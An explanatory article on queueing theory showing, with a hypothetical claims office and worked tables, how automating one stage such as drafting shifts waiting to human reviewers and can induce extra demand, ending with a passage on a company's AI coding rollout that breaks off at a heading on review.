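# How adding automated stages to human-staffed processes changes queues and waiting times

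## What decides how long work waits for a person?

Much of the work in offices, hospitals and factories passes through several stages, some staffed by people and others run by machines. The time a job takes from start to finish is the time spent working on it plus the time it waits in queues. Automation changes the working time directly, but its effect on the waiting time is harder to see. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to work out that effect. Some of its earliest results came from the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied waiting at telephone exchanges around the start of the twentieth century, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Planners now apply the same mathematics to call centres, emergency departments and chip factories.

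In a hypothetical small claims office, every claim passes through two stages, neither of them automated yet. At stage 1, a drafter reads the claim and writes a proposed decision. At stage 2, a reviewer checks the draft and signs it off. Each stage has one worker and its own queue, and both workers take claims in order of arrival. On average, six claims arrive per hour, a draft takes 9 minutes and a review takes 8. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

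The *arrival rate*, λ, is the average number of jobs that reach a stage per unit of time, here 6 an hour. The *service time*, s, is the time a worker spends on one job, excluding waiting. The *utilisation*, ρ, is the share of the stage's capacity that arriving work uses. For one worker, it equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average service time. Six reviews of 8 minutes make 48 minutes of work an hour, so the reviewer's utilisation is 0.8. The drafter's is 54 minutes out of 60, or 0.9. If several workers share a stage, its utilisation is the same product divided by the number of workers.

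A queue is *stable* when utilisation is below one. If 8 drafts an hour reached the reviewer, who can finish only 7.5, the backlog would grow by half a draft every hour, or four every working day, and there would be no long-run average wait. The queue also grows without limit at a utilisation of exactly one, unless neither arrivals nor service times vary at all (Adan and Resing, 2015, *Queueing Systems*).

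Two measures of delay matter. *Waiting time* is the time a job spends in a queue before anyone starts on it. *Time in system* is waiting time plus service time, from the job's arrival to its completion. It can be measured for one stage or for the whole office.

### Why queues form when there is capacity to spare

The reviewer has 12 free minutes in every hour. If a draft arrived exactly every 10 minutes and every review took exactly 8, no draft would ever wait. Real work is less tidy. Here is one possible hour with the same six drafts and the same 48 minutes of reviewing:

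| Draft | Arrives at minute | Review takes | Waits | Finished at minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 22 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 27 |
| 4 | 31 | 6 | 0 | 37 |
| 5 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 49 |
| 6 | 52 | 6 | 0 | 58 |

The reviewer is still idle for 12 minutes, as in the tidy hour, but the drafts now wait a total of 21 minutes because three arrive close together and the second is slow to review. The reviewer's idle time comes later, when there are no drafts to review. When a process has enough capacity, queues form only because idle time can't be moved to the periods when work is waiting.

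The waits in the table come from Lindley's equation, a rule in queueing theory. A job's wait equals the previous job's wait plus the previous job's service time, minus the time between their arrivals, or zero if the result is negative. Draft 3 waits 5 + 14 − 3 = 16 minutes. For draft 4, the result is 16 + 5 − 25 = −4, so it waits zero minutes, and the 4 spare minutes don't carry over to shorten later waits.

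### Little's law

One relation holds for nearly any queue, however irregular. Little's law, after the operations researcher John Little, who published a proof in 1961, states that the average number of jobs present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time in system:

L = λ × T

The hour in the table is enough to check Little's law. The six drafts spent 21 minutes waiting and 48 under review, 69 minutes in all. Dividing that total by the hour's 60 minutes gives an average of 1.15 drafts present, and dividing it by the six drafts gives an average of 11.5 minutes each. Drafts arrived at a rate of 0.1 a minute, and 0.1 × 11.5 = 1.15. The results match because both averages come from the same 69 minutes. The physical reason for the law, according to Little (2011) in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, is that a customer standing in line simultaneously adds to the number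 of people present and the total minutes waited.

People use the law to calculate a number that is hard to measure from two that are easy to measure. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, describe a student who receives 50 messages a day that need an answer and has, on average, 150 unanswered ones in her inbox. She therefore takes about three days to reply, a figure she can calculate without timing any messages. In the claims office, where 6 drafts an hour reach stage 2, a manager who finds an average of 4 drafts there, counting the one under review, can conclude that a draft spends 4/6 of an hour, or 40 minutes, at that stage. The law also applies to each part of the stage. If an average of 3.2 of those drafts are in the queue, the average wait is 32 minutes. If each draft then spends 8 minutes on the reviewer's desk, there is an average of 0.8 of a draft on the desk, which is the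 reviewer's utilisation.

The law needs remarkably few assumptions. The order of service makes no difference, nor does the number of workers or the shape of the service times. Arrivals can surge at noon and dry up by evening. Over any period that begins and ends with an empty system, the relation is exact. Little shows that it stays exact even when work is left over at either end, provided that jobs already present at the start count as arrivals and only the time inside the period counts as waiting. (For an office with a large old backlog that proviso matters, since the resulting average leaves out all the waiting done before the count began.)

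Little's law cannot predict the wait from the arrival rate alone. With 6 drafts arriving an hour, an office could have 4 drafts and a 40-minute wait, or 40 drafts and a wait of nearly 7 hours. Predicting the wait also requires knowing something about how busy the worker is and how irregular the work is.

### The one-worker formula

The simplest forecasting model assumes that jobs arrive at random, with an arrival equally likely at every moment whatever has happened before. This is called a Poisson process, and Adan and Resing note that it approximates many real streams of arrivals well. The model also assumes that service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a small number of very long ones. If reviews average 8 minutes, about 63% would take less than the average and about 5% would take more than 24 minutes. The exponential distribution is also memoryless, meaning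 that however long a review has already lasted, the expected time remaining is still 8 minutes.

With these assumptions the average wait takes only a few lines to derive. A draft that arrives at random finds, on average, L drafts ahead of it. Each of them needs s minutes more, including the one under review, because of the memoryless property. So the newcomer waits L × s and then has its own review, which makes its time in system T = L × s + s. Little's law supplies the second equation, L = λ × T. Substituting one into the other, and writing ρ for λ × s, gives T = s/(1 − ρ). Taking away the service time leaves the waiting time:

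W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

For the reviewer, with s at 8 minutes, the formula gives these long-run averages:

| Utilisation | Drafts arriving per hour | Average wait (minutes) | Average time at stage 2 (minutes) | Average number present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 32 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6.75 | 72 | 80 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 7.125 | 152 | 160 | 19 |

When a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a draft waits on average four times as long as its review takes. An extra three-quarters of a draft an hour, a rise of one-eighth, makes the reviewer 90% busy and more than doubles the wait. A further rise of about one-eighteenth doubles it again. The wait grows this fast because its formula divides by 1 − ρ, the reviewer's spare capacity. That capacity clears backlogs, and going from 80% to 90% busy cuts it in half. The post *Queue Nonlinearity* compares the average number of jobs present,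 which rises by four as the reviewer goes from zero to 80% busy and by another five from 80% to 90%.

Individual waits also vary widely around the average. At a utilisation of 0.8, the mean wait is 32 minutes, but one draft in five does not wait at all because the reviewer is free, and about 11% wait more than 80 minutes. These are long-run figures, so an office that starts each Monday with an empty queue will at first have somewhat shorter waits than the table shows, especially at high utilisations, where the queue takes longest to build up.

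### How much the irregularity matters

Exponential service times are a convenience, and plenty of real work is either steadier or wilder. The usual measure is the *squared coefficient of variation*, c², which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is 0 for something that never varies and 1 for the exponential distribution. When arrivals are Poisson and service times have any distribution at all, the exact average wait is

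W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c² of service)/2

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, from the early 1930s. If every review took exactly 8 minutes, the last factor would be one half, and the wait would drop from 32 minutes to 16 at a utilisation of 0.8 and from 72 to 36 at 0.9. For 8-minute reviews at a utilisation of 0.9, Adan and Resing's table implies waits of 54 minutes when c² is 0.5, 45 minutes when it is 0.25 and just under 40 when it is 0.1. Perfectly regular reviews can only halve the wait under exponential review times, because the arrivals are still random.

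More variation in review times makes drafts wait longer, even if the average review time stays the same. A draft that arrives while the reviewer is busy has to wait for the rest of the current review. If every review takes 8 minutes, that remainder averages 4 minutes. But when review times vary around the same average, a draft is more likely to arrive during a long review, because long reviews take up more of the day, so the average remainder is longer. It is the full 8 minutes if review times are exponentially distributed.

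Uneven caseloads can push c² well above 1. Suppose nine drafts in ten take 4 minutes to review and the tenth takes 44. The average is still 8 minutes and the utilisation still 0.8, but c² is now 2.25, and the average wait rises from 32 minutes to 52. An office that tracked only its average review time could not explain the increase.

Arrivals can differ from the Poisson pattern too. The drafts that reach the reviewer come from the drafter's desk, and whatever rhythm the drafter has is passed along. The mathematician John Kingman published an approximation in the 1960s that handles both kinds of irregularity at once. In the form given in *Non-Markovian Queues and Approximations*, it multiplies the one-worker result by the average of the two measures:

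W ≈ s × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c² of arrivals + c² of service)/2

The c² of arrivals refers to the gaps between them. For Poisson arrivals it equals 1, and Kingman's formula becomes the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which is exact. For other arrival patterns, the approximation is most reliable when the worker is busy. For example, if drafts arrive at fixed intervals and review times are exponentially distributed, Kingman's formula gives a wait of 36 minutes at a utilisation of 0.9, where an exact calculation gives about 33. At 0.5 it gives 4 minutes, where the exact wait is about 2. That is a relative error of about 100%, but a difference of two minutes will rarely matter to a manager.

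The formula is practical because a log of when drafts arrived and how long each review took is enough to estimate all of its inputs.

### Several workers and one queue

Most offices have more than one reviewer. If they share a single queue, so that the next draft goes to whoever is free first, the wait is much shorter than the one-worker formula would suggest. The tool for this case is the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a new arrival finds every worker busy. It keeps the assumptions of Poisson arrivals and exponential service times. Once that probability is known, the average wait for n workers is

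W = (probability that all are busy) × s/(n × (1 − ρ))

The term n × (1 − ρ) has a plain meaning: it is the average number of idle workers. Adan and Resing work the formula out for a utilisation of 0.9, with arrivals growing in step with the staff. Put in terms of 8-minute reviews, their figures are:

| Reviewers sharing one queue | Chance that a draft has to wait | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
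| 1 | 0.90 | 72 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 34 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 2 |

As more reviewers share a queue, the chance of waiting falls slowly but the length of the wait falls fast, because with ten busy reviewers somebody finishes every 48 seconds or so. Sharing a queue also prevents one reviewer from sitting idle while drafts wait for another. At this utilisation, drafts would wait 72 minutes if two reviewers kept separate queues, but 34 minutes if they shared one.

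Work still waits a long time for a large team if utilisation is too high. Adan and Resing repeat the calculation with the total slack fixed at one-tenth of a worker, whatever the team's size. Twenty reviewers are then busy 99.5% of the time, and the average wait is 78 minutes, slightly worse than for one reviewer at 90%. At equal utilisation, work waits less for a larger team because the team has more idle people. When work varies more or less than in the exponential case, planners commonly multiply the Erlang C result by the factor Kingman used.

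Call centres have used Erlang C for decades to decide how many agents to put on duty in each half-hour. In *Telephone Call Centers*, Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003) explain that this use assumes constant arrival and service rates within the interval, a queue that settles quickly into its long-run pattern, and callers who never hang up. No real call centre strictly meets these assumptions, but when they plotted average wait against utilisation for 3,867 hourly intervals at one fairly small centre, the points followed the theoretical curve. Individual hours scattered widely around it, and averaging neighbouring points made the pattern much clearer. The theory therefore describes the general relationship between utilisation and average wait, but does not reliably predict the wait in a particular hour.

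Another assumption is that people work at the same speed however the queue is arranged. Chicago Booth reports an experiment by Masha Shunko, Julie Niederhoff and Yaroslav Rosokha in which checkout clerks serving one shared line worked about 10% more slowly than clerks who each had their own line. At a utilisation of 0.9, a slowdown of that size would remove nearly all the spare capacity and nearly all the benefit of sharing a line.

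### The bottleneck

In a series of stages, the one with the highest utilisation is the *bottleneck*. (Some writers reserve the word for a stage at 100% utilisation, but INFICON, a supplier to chip factories, notes in a tutorial that common use is looser.) In the claims office, the bottleneck is drafting, with a utilisation of 0.9 compared with 0.8 for reviewing. The drafter can finish at most 6.67 claims an hour and the reviewer 7.5, so the office cannot keep up with more than 6.67 an hour, however fast the reviewer works.

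A stage can be the bottleneck even if another stage takes longer per job. If a draft took 27 minutes but four drafters shared the work, their utilisation would be about 0.68, and the reviewer, who takes 8 minutes a claim, would be the bottleneck. The longest queue can also form somewhere other than the bottleneck, because waiting depends on irregularity as well as load. A drafter who is 90% busy with near-identical claims can have a shorter queue than a reviewer who is 80% busy with claims that vary widely.

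## Does speeding up one stage lengthen the wait at the next?

Speeding up one stage often lengthens the wait at the next, although the work still finishes at least as early as before. Suppose the claims office hands drafting to software that writes a draft in one minute. Claims no longer pile up at drafting, so they reach the reviewer almost as soon as they arrive at the office, and in the same bunches. A reviewer whose in-tray used to be empty now has a full one, and might reasonably conclude that the software has slowed the office down. To check this, the office would need to track each claim through both queues until it leaves the office.

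The simplest model has two stages in series, drafting and then review, with one worker or machine at each. Both stages take claims in order of arrival, and any number of claims can wait between them. Speeding up drafting doesn't change when claims arrive at the drafting stage or how long each one takes to review.

### When a claim leaves each stage

The reviewer can start on a claim once its draft is ready and the previous claim is off the desk. Whichever of those happens later sets the starting time, so

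exit from review = max(exit from drafting, previous claim's exit from review) + review time

Drafting follows the same rule, except that the claim's arrival at the office replaces its exit from an earlier stage. This is Lindley's equation again, written in clock times instead of waits. *Recursive Equations Based Models of Queueing Systems* (Krivulin, 1994) writes it out for any number of stages, and *One-point fluctuations for exponential last passage percolation under upper-tail conditioning* (2026) applies the same recursion to an infinite row of stages with an unlimited backlog at the first.

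The recursion shows that faster drafting cannot delay any claim. If no draft takes longer than it used to, the first claim leaves drafting no later than before. The second starts at its own arrival or at the first claim's exit, whichever is later. Neither time is later than before, so the second claim also leaves no later. The same reasoning applies to each subsequent claim at drafting, and then to every claim at review. The argument doesn't depend on averages, randomness or stable queues, so it holds for a single busy morning as well as the long run.

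Working the recursion all the way back gives a formula for the finishing time, which *Tail asymptotics for monotone-separable networks* derives for two stages. Claim k leaves the office at the largest value of

arrival of claim i + drafting times of claims i to j + review times of claims j to k

over all choices of i and j with i ≤ j ≤ k. Each choice is a possible chain of hold-ups. Claim i arrives, the drafter works without a break from claim i to claim j, and the reviewer then works without a break from claim j to claim k. The longest chain is the one that decides when claim k gets out. Drafting times only ever add to a chain, so shortening them cannot make the longest chain longer.

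An example with five claims shows both effects. The claims arrive at minutes 0, 2, 4, 6 and 30, and every review takes 8 minutes. The table compares drafting times of 10 minutes and 1 minute.

| Claim | Arrives | Wait for review (10-minute drafts) | Finished (10-minute drafts) | Wait for review (1-minute drafts) | Finished (1-minute drafts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 28 | 6 | 17 |
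| 3 | 4 | 0 | 38 | 12 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 48 | 18 | 33 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 58 | 2 | 41 |

When each draft takes 10 minutes, no claim waits for review, because the reviewer finishes each one in 8 minutes, before the next draft arrives. The claims wait a total of 58 minutes, all for the drafter. When each draft takes 1 minute, the claims wait a total of 38 minutes, all for the reviewer. A manager who looked only at the review queue would see waiting rise from zero to 38 minutes, but the first claim finishes 9 minutes earlier than before and the fifth finishes 17 minutes earlier.

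With slow drafting, the fifth claim's longest chain starts at minute 0 and runs through five drafts and one review, which takes 58 minutes. With fast drafting, the longest chain is one draft and five reviews, which takes 41 minutes, so the claim finishes 17 minutes sooner. Even instant drafting would save only one more minute, because the five reviews take 40 minutes.

### What the proof needs

The proof assumes that every draft takes no longer than before, not just that the average falls. It also assumes that claims stay in order, which may not hold with several drafters. Suppose claims A and B arrive at minutes 0 and 1 and go to separate drafters, who take 10 minutes each. A reaches the reviewer at minute 10 and finishes at 18, and B finishes at 26. Now B's drafter gets a tool that cuts the job to 5 minutes. B reaches the reviewer at minute 6 and occupies them until 14, so A finishes at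 22, four minutes later than before. The reviewer still completes the first and second reviews earlier than before, but B is now first and A second. Krivulin also distinguishes the k-th job to arrive from the k-th to leave at stages with several workers.

The argument still holds when only a limited number of claims can wait between the stages. Krivulin's equations for that case include an extra term for the time a finished draft spends blocked, but they still use only maximum and addition, so shorter drafting times cannot make any claim leave later.

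A claim can also wait longer without finishing later. In the same example of five claims with 7-minute drafts, claim 4 leaves drafting at minute 28, waits 3 minutes for the reviewer and finishes at minute 39. If that one draft had taken 4 minutes, the claim would have waited 6 minutes for the reviewer and still finished at minute 39. Its total waiting time would have risen by 3 minutes, with no change in its time in the system. When all drafting gets faster, this effect disappears on average. Niu (2016), in *On the comparison of waiting times in tandem queues*, proves that every job's expected total waiting time falls as the whole distribution of service times becomes smaller, in a precisely defined sense. The proof covers series in which each stage has either one worker or several identical workers with constant service times.

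### When service times are constant

The chain formula simplifies if drafting time is the same for every claim and review time is too. A chain from claim i to claim k then contains one drafting time, one review time and k − i further service times, each from either stage. In the longest chain, all of these further times come from the slower stage. Claim k's total wait across both queues therefore equals its wait at a single stage with the longer of the two service times.

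Avi-Itzhak published the general result in 1965, in *A Sequence of Service Stations with Arbitrary Input and Regular Service Times*. It covers any number of stages and any pattern of arrivals, provided that all stages have the same number of workers. Neither the order of the stages nor the amount of waiting room between them changes a job's time in system. The total wait is therefore the same as if the slowest stage came first. Jobs would then leave that stage too far apart for a queue to form at any faster stage after it, so the slowest stage accounts for all the waiting.

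The five claims fit the result exactly. Their total waits over both queues are 0, 6, 12, 18 and 2 minutes whether drafts take 7 minutes or 1 minute, because the 8-minute review is the longer stage in both cases. Most of that waiting is for the drafter when drafts take 7 minutes, but all of it is for the reviewer when they take 1 minute.

If claims arrive at random, averaging 5 an hour, the reviewer is busy two-thirds of the time. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the long-run average wait for drafting. Applied to the slower stage, it gives the average total wait for drafting and review. Subtracting the wait for drafting from this total gives the wait for review.

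| Drafting time (minutes) | Wait for drafting | Wait for review | Total waiting | Time in system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 43 |
| 9 | 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 | 30.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 8 | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 7.95 | 8 | 17 |

Cutting drafting from 10 minutes to 1 reduces total waiting from 25 minutes to 8, even though the wait for review rises from nothing to nearly 8. The whole reduction comes from cutting drafting from 10 minutes to 8, while drafting is still the bottleneck. Below 8 minutes, faster drafting only moves waiting from the drafting queue to the review queue, and the office saves only the drafting time itself. If drafts took 7 minutes to begin with, cutting them to 1 would more than double the wait for review and leave total waiting unchanged.

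Few human reviewers take exactly 8 minutes every time. Friedman (1965), in *Reduction Methods for Tandem Queuing Systems*, allows one single-worker stage to have variable times, as long as they never fall below the constant times of the other stages. (For a stage with several workers, the service time is divided by the number of workers.) This fits a fast machine followed by a person fairly well. In the uneven caseload described earlier, nine reviews in ten take 4 minutes and the tenth takes 44. At 5 claims an hour, the total wait is 26 minutes for any constant drafting time up to 4 minutes, the same as if claims went straight to the reviewer, so speeding up the machine from 4 minutes to 1 would not change the total wait.

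The consistency of the machine's speed matters more than these examples suggest. Drafting software might take 1 minute for 98 claims in 100 but stall for two hours on each of the other two. It would average about 3.4 minutes per claim, less than half the time of a drafter who takes exactly 7. But claims would queue during the stalls, and at 5 random arrivals an hour they would spend an average of about 20 minutes at the drafting stage. The 8-minute review brings the total to about 28 minutes, not counting any wait for the reviewer, compared with 23 minutes for the whole process under the steady drafter. This does not contradict the proof, since some drafts now take far longer than they did.

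### Why the drafter's speed sometimes makes no difference

Suppose drafting and review times both follow the exponential distribution, still with 5 random arrivals an hour and reviews that average 8 minutes. A draft then waits an average of 16 minutes for review, whether drafting averages 10 minutes or 1. The faster drafting cuts a claim's average total time in the office from 84 minutes to about 25, but all of the improvement comes at the drafting stage.

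The reason is a theorem from Paul Burke's *The Output of a Queuing System* (1956). If jobs arrive in a Poisson stream and service times are exponential, then in the long run completed jobs leave in a Poisson stream at the same rate, whatever the number of workers. The reviewer therefore receives drafts in the same random pattern whether the drafter is slow or fast.

Burke's case is narrow. Whitt and You (2018), in *Heavy-Traffic Limit of the GI/GI/1 Stationary Departure Process*, call the output of a general one-worker queue "remarkably complicated". *A Characterization of M/G/1 Queues with Renewal Departure Processes* finds that even with Poisson arrivals, the gaps between departures are independent of one another in only four situations. One is a stage whose service takes no time, so arrivals pass straight through with their pattern unchanged. Very fast automation approaches this limit.

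What separates Burke's result from the constant-time result is how much the first stage smooths the flow. A drafter who is always busy sends out drafts at intervals equal to the drafting times, so the output is as regular or irregular as the drafting. A drafter who is almost always idle sends each claim on soon after it arrives, so the output looks like the arrivals. For cases in between, planners use an approximation:

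c² of departures = ρ² × c² of service + (1 − ρ²) × c² of arrivals

Here ρ is the utilisation of the first stage. The approximation is part of the Queueing Network Analyzer, a program Whitt developed at Bell Laboratories to estimate congestion one stage at a time and described in *The Queueing Network Analyzer* (1983). Technion's lecture notes *Nonparametric (Generalized) Jackson Networks* (1997) give the rule and a version for several workers.

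Putting the result into Kingman's formula gives an estimated wait for review. The table lists these estimates for 5 random arrivals an hour and reviews that average 8 minutes.

| Drafting stage | c² of its output | Wait for review, constant reviews (minutes) | Wait for review, exponential reviews (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 minutes | 0.31 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| Always 7 minutes | 0.66 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
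| Always 1 minute | 0.99 | 7.9 | 15.9 |
| Exponential, any stable average | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Usually 5 minutes, one in ten takes 55 | 1.87 | 14.9 | 22.9 |

The estimates are rough when the drafter is steady and busy. With constant review times, the exact waits for the first three rows are 0, 3.1 and 7.95 minutes, so the approximation is far off for the slow drafter but very close for the fast machine. It still shows correctly that faster drafting lengthens the wait for review. The last column, where review times vary, is probably closer to most offices than the one beside it. There, replacing a steady 10-minute drafter with a 1-minute machine raises the wait for review from about 10 minutes to about 16.

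The last row shows the opposite effect. That drafter also averages 10 minutes, but an occasional 55-minute draft holds up the claims behind it, which then reach review in quick succession. Replacing this drafter with the 1-minute machine shortens the estimated wait for review from about 23 minutes to 16. So a faster first stage lengthens the next queue if the old stage was steadier than the arrivals, and shortens it if the old stage was more erratic.

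A team smooths the flow of work less than one person with the same capacity does. Four drafters who each take exactly 40 minutes have the same combined capacity as one who takes 10, but the multi-worker version of the rule gives their output a c² of 0.65, compared with 0.31 for the single drafter. If review times are exponential, the estimated wait for review rises from about 13 minutes with the four drafters to about 16 after automation. Other things being equal, automating a team's work should therefore lengthen the wait at the next stage less than automating one person's.

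### Irregular arrivals that reappear at the bottleneck

The approximation treats each stage separately and summarises the flow between stages in a single number, which can make it very inaccurate for a long series. Suresh and Whitt showed this in *The heavy-traffic bottleneck phenomenon in open queueing networks* (1990) by simulating nine one-worker stages in a row, all with exponential service times. The first eight stages had a utilisation of 0.6 and the ninth 0.9. They compared perfectly regular arrivals with very irregular ones (c² = 8).

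*Appendix to A Robust Queueing Network Analyzer Based on Indices of Dispersion* (Whitt and You, 2020) reprints the simulated waits next to several forecasts. The table's unit of time is the average gap between arrivals, and its middle row comes from the exact theory for random arrivals.

| Arrivals at the first stage | Wait at stage 8 | Wait at stage 9 | Forecast for stage 9 from c² |
|---|---|---|---|
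| Regular (c² = 0) | 0.8 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Random (c² = 1) | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Very irregular (c² = 8) | 1.4 | 30.1 | 8.9 |

Irregular arrivals produce a wait at stage 9 six times as long as regular arrivals do. This effect could easily be missed at stage 8, where the three cases look fairly similar. The simulated figure of 30.1 has a margin of error of about 17%, which is far too small to explain the difference from the forecast of 8.9.

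The forecast fails because the formula multiplies the difference between c² and 1 by 0.64 at each exponential stage with a utilisation of 0.6. After eight stages only about 3% of the difference remains, so a c² of 8 has fallen to 1.2, and the approximation treats the flow into stage 9 as almost random.

But c² measures the gaps between neighbouring jobs, and a lightly loaded stage changes little besides those gaps. If thirty jobs arrive in a burst, the stage spaces them out a little, and all thirty still come out soon afterwards. A queue at 0.6 utilization can absorb the burst quickly, while one at 0.9 is still working through it when the next burst arrives. *Diffusion Parameters of Flows in Stable Queueing Networks* (Nazarathy and Scheinhardt, 2013) proves the long-run version of this. In a stable network, the variability of the flows over long periods depends on the arrivals and the routing,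 not on service times.

Dai, Nguyen and Reiman describe a theoretical limit in which, as one stage's utilisation approaches 1, its waits behave as if the outside arrivals reached it directly. Applying this to stage 9 by using the original c² in Kingman's formula gives 36 for the irregular arrivals and 4 for the regular ones, both much closer to the simulation than the stage-by-stage forecasts. Whitt and You get closer still by tracking how much the number of arrivals varies over periods of different lengths. The three versions of their method that they tested gave between 29 and 35 for the irregular arrivals, and between 4.1 and 5.0 for the regular ones.

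*Variability Functions for Parametric-Decomposition Approximations of Queueing Networks* points out that the effect also helps the office when arrivals are unusually steady. A row of quick automated stages will not protect a busy reviewer from surges in demand. A log of the gaps between drafts can look harmlessly random even when there are surges, so planners get a better picture by counting the drafts that arrive each hour and each day.

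### Demand that a slow stage was hiding

So far every stage has had enough capacity. If the drafter at stage 1 could not keep up, the reviewer has received only the work the drafter could finish, which is less than the full demand.

Suppose 7 claims arrive an hour, the drafter can finish 6 and the reviewer can finish 6.5. Before automation, the drafting queue grows by one claim an hour, or 8 in an 8-hour day. The reviewer receives 6 drafts an hour, a utilisation of 0.92, so the review queue is stable. When software takes over drafting, all 7 claims an hour reach the reviewer, who can still finish only 6.5. The review queue then grows by half a claim an hour, or 4 a day, as long as nothing else changes.

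The office has still improved. It finishes 52 claims a day instead of 48, and its total backlog grows half as fast. But the backlog is now at the review stage, where the queue used to be under control, so someone who judged the project by that queue alone would call it a failure.

The old backlog also moves to the reviewer. If the office had been falling behind for 20 working days, 160 claims would be waiting for a draft on the day the software starts. At one draft a minute, the software clears them and the new arrivals in about three hours. By late morning the reviewer has roughly 160 drafts waiting, so a claim that arrives then waits about 25 working hours for review. The day before, it would have waited about 27 working hours for a draft.

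This case is easy to misjudge in advance because the review stage's records show 6 drafts an hour, which is below its capacity of 6.5. Only a count of claims entering the process shows that the reviewer will need to handle 7 an hour, and that count leaves out the claims already in the backlog.

Daily averages can also hide an overload that lasts only part of the day. Take the original office, where drafts take 9 minutes and reviews 8, and let 9 claims an hour arrive in the four morning hours and 3 an hour in the four afternoon hours. The average is still 6 an hour, below the reviewer's capacity of 7.5. Ignoring random variation, the drafter falls about 9 claims behind by noon, while the reviewer never gets more than 6.67 drafts an hour and keeps up. With instant drafting, the reviewer gets 9 an hour all morning, is 6 drafts behind by noon and needs another 80 minutes to catch up. *Transitory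 Queueing Networks* (2017) points out that bottlenecks are usually defined by long-term averages, but that over a single shift the bottleneck commonly moves from one stage to another.

### What could still make claims finish later

Automation can cause a real slowdown only if it changes something that the recursion holds fixed, such as the arrival of claims. If quick drafting makes claims easier to file, or lets the office take on work it used to turn away, more claims will reach the reviewer, and the extra claims can delay those that would have come anyway.

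A person may also need longer to check a machine's draft than a colleague's, and any error they miss creates extra work later. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a human team whose tasks arrive at random. Some tasks go through an AI system, and a person must check its output. In that model, the average wait across the workflow can rise even as the average human time per task falls.

Other systems are not a fixed series of stages, because some jobs never reach a person. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) describes customer support in which a chatbot takes every request first and passes on those it cannot resolve. Staff then get fewer cases, but these may be harder and take longer, so halving the number of cases need not halve the work. Staff may also take up cases in a different order.

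Finally, the recursion assumes that the length of a review doesn't depend on how many drafts are waiting, but a reviewer who sees forty in the queue may hurry, skip checks or tire.

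## What happens when automation sends more work downstream?

People usually start more jobs when each one takes less effort to produce. The proof that faster drafting cannot delay any claim assumed fixed arrivals, but slow drafting also limits how many claims arrive. Someone who needs an afternoon to write an appeal will file it only if the case seems worth an afternoon. If software writes the appeal in five minutes, weaker cases become worth filing, and people who never filed before may begin to. Road planners call this effect *induced demand* when a new lane attracts drivers who would otherwise have stayed at home.

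The work of checking each appeal doesn't shrink to match. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who review software code and describe the same imbalance, with AI making code easier to write while reviewers' attention is still scarce. The submitter saves effort and someone else does the extra checking, so the submitter has little reason to submit less when reviewers are busy. Long waits may eventually discourage submissions, but only after a queue has formed.

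### How much extra work cancels the gain

In the original claims office, with 6 random arrivals an hour and exponential service times, a claim spends an average of 90 minutes at drafting and 40 at review, or 130 in all. Software that drafts in an average of 1 minute cuts the total to 41 minutes. The next table shows how that total changes if the software also attracts more claims.

| Claims per hour | Rise in claims | Reviewer's utilisation | Average time in the office (minutes) |
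|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | none | 0.80 | 41 |
| 6.5 | 8% | 0.87 | 61 |
| 7 | 17% | 0.93 | 121 |
| 7.25 | 21% | 0.97 | 241 |
| 7.5 | 25% | 1.00 | grows without limit |

When demand rises to just above 7 claims an hour, the average claim takes as long as it did before the software. That increase of about 17% eliminates a saving of an hour and a half per claim.

The old office could not have handled 7 claims an hour either, because its drafter could finish only 6.67. But the people who would have filed anyway can now wait longer than they did when a person wrote the drafts.

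A simple rule gives the reviewers' new workload:

new utilisation = old utilisation × growth in jobs × growth in review time per job ÷ growth in reviewing capacity

If the number of jobs doubles and nothing else changes, only reviewers who used to be less than half busy can keep up.

### A company that set out to double its output

Software development is a good place to look for this effect because its tools record when each piece of work arrives and who reviews it. A developer proposes a change to a program by submitting a *pull request*. Other developers review the change, and someone then merges it into the shared code.

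In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 changes, from January 2024 to April 2026.

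Because developers took up AI in different months, He and colleagues could compare each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, then subtract the change over the same months among co-workers whose use of AI had not changed. Statisticians call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Very little of the rise happened at the time of the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with use. In the researchers' main estimate, AI had raised a typical developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026, and company-wide trends made up the rest of the doubling.

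The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. Each developer's output of new features and bug fixes also grew faster than their overall output. This fits induced demand, in which people take on work they would once have postponed or never started. He and colleagues could not tell, however, whether the added fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

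### What happened to review

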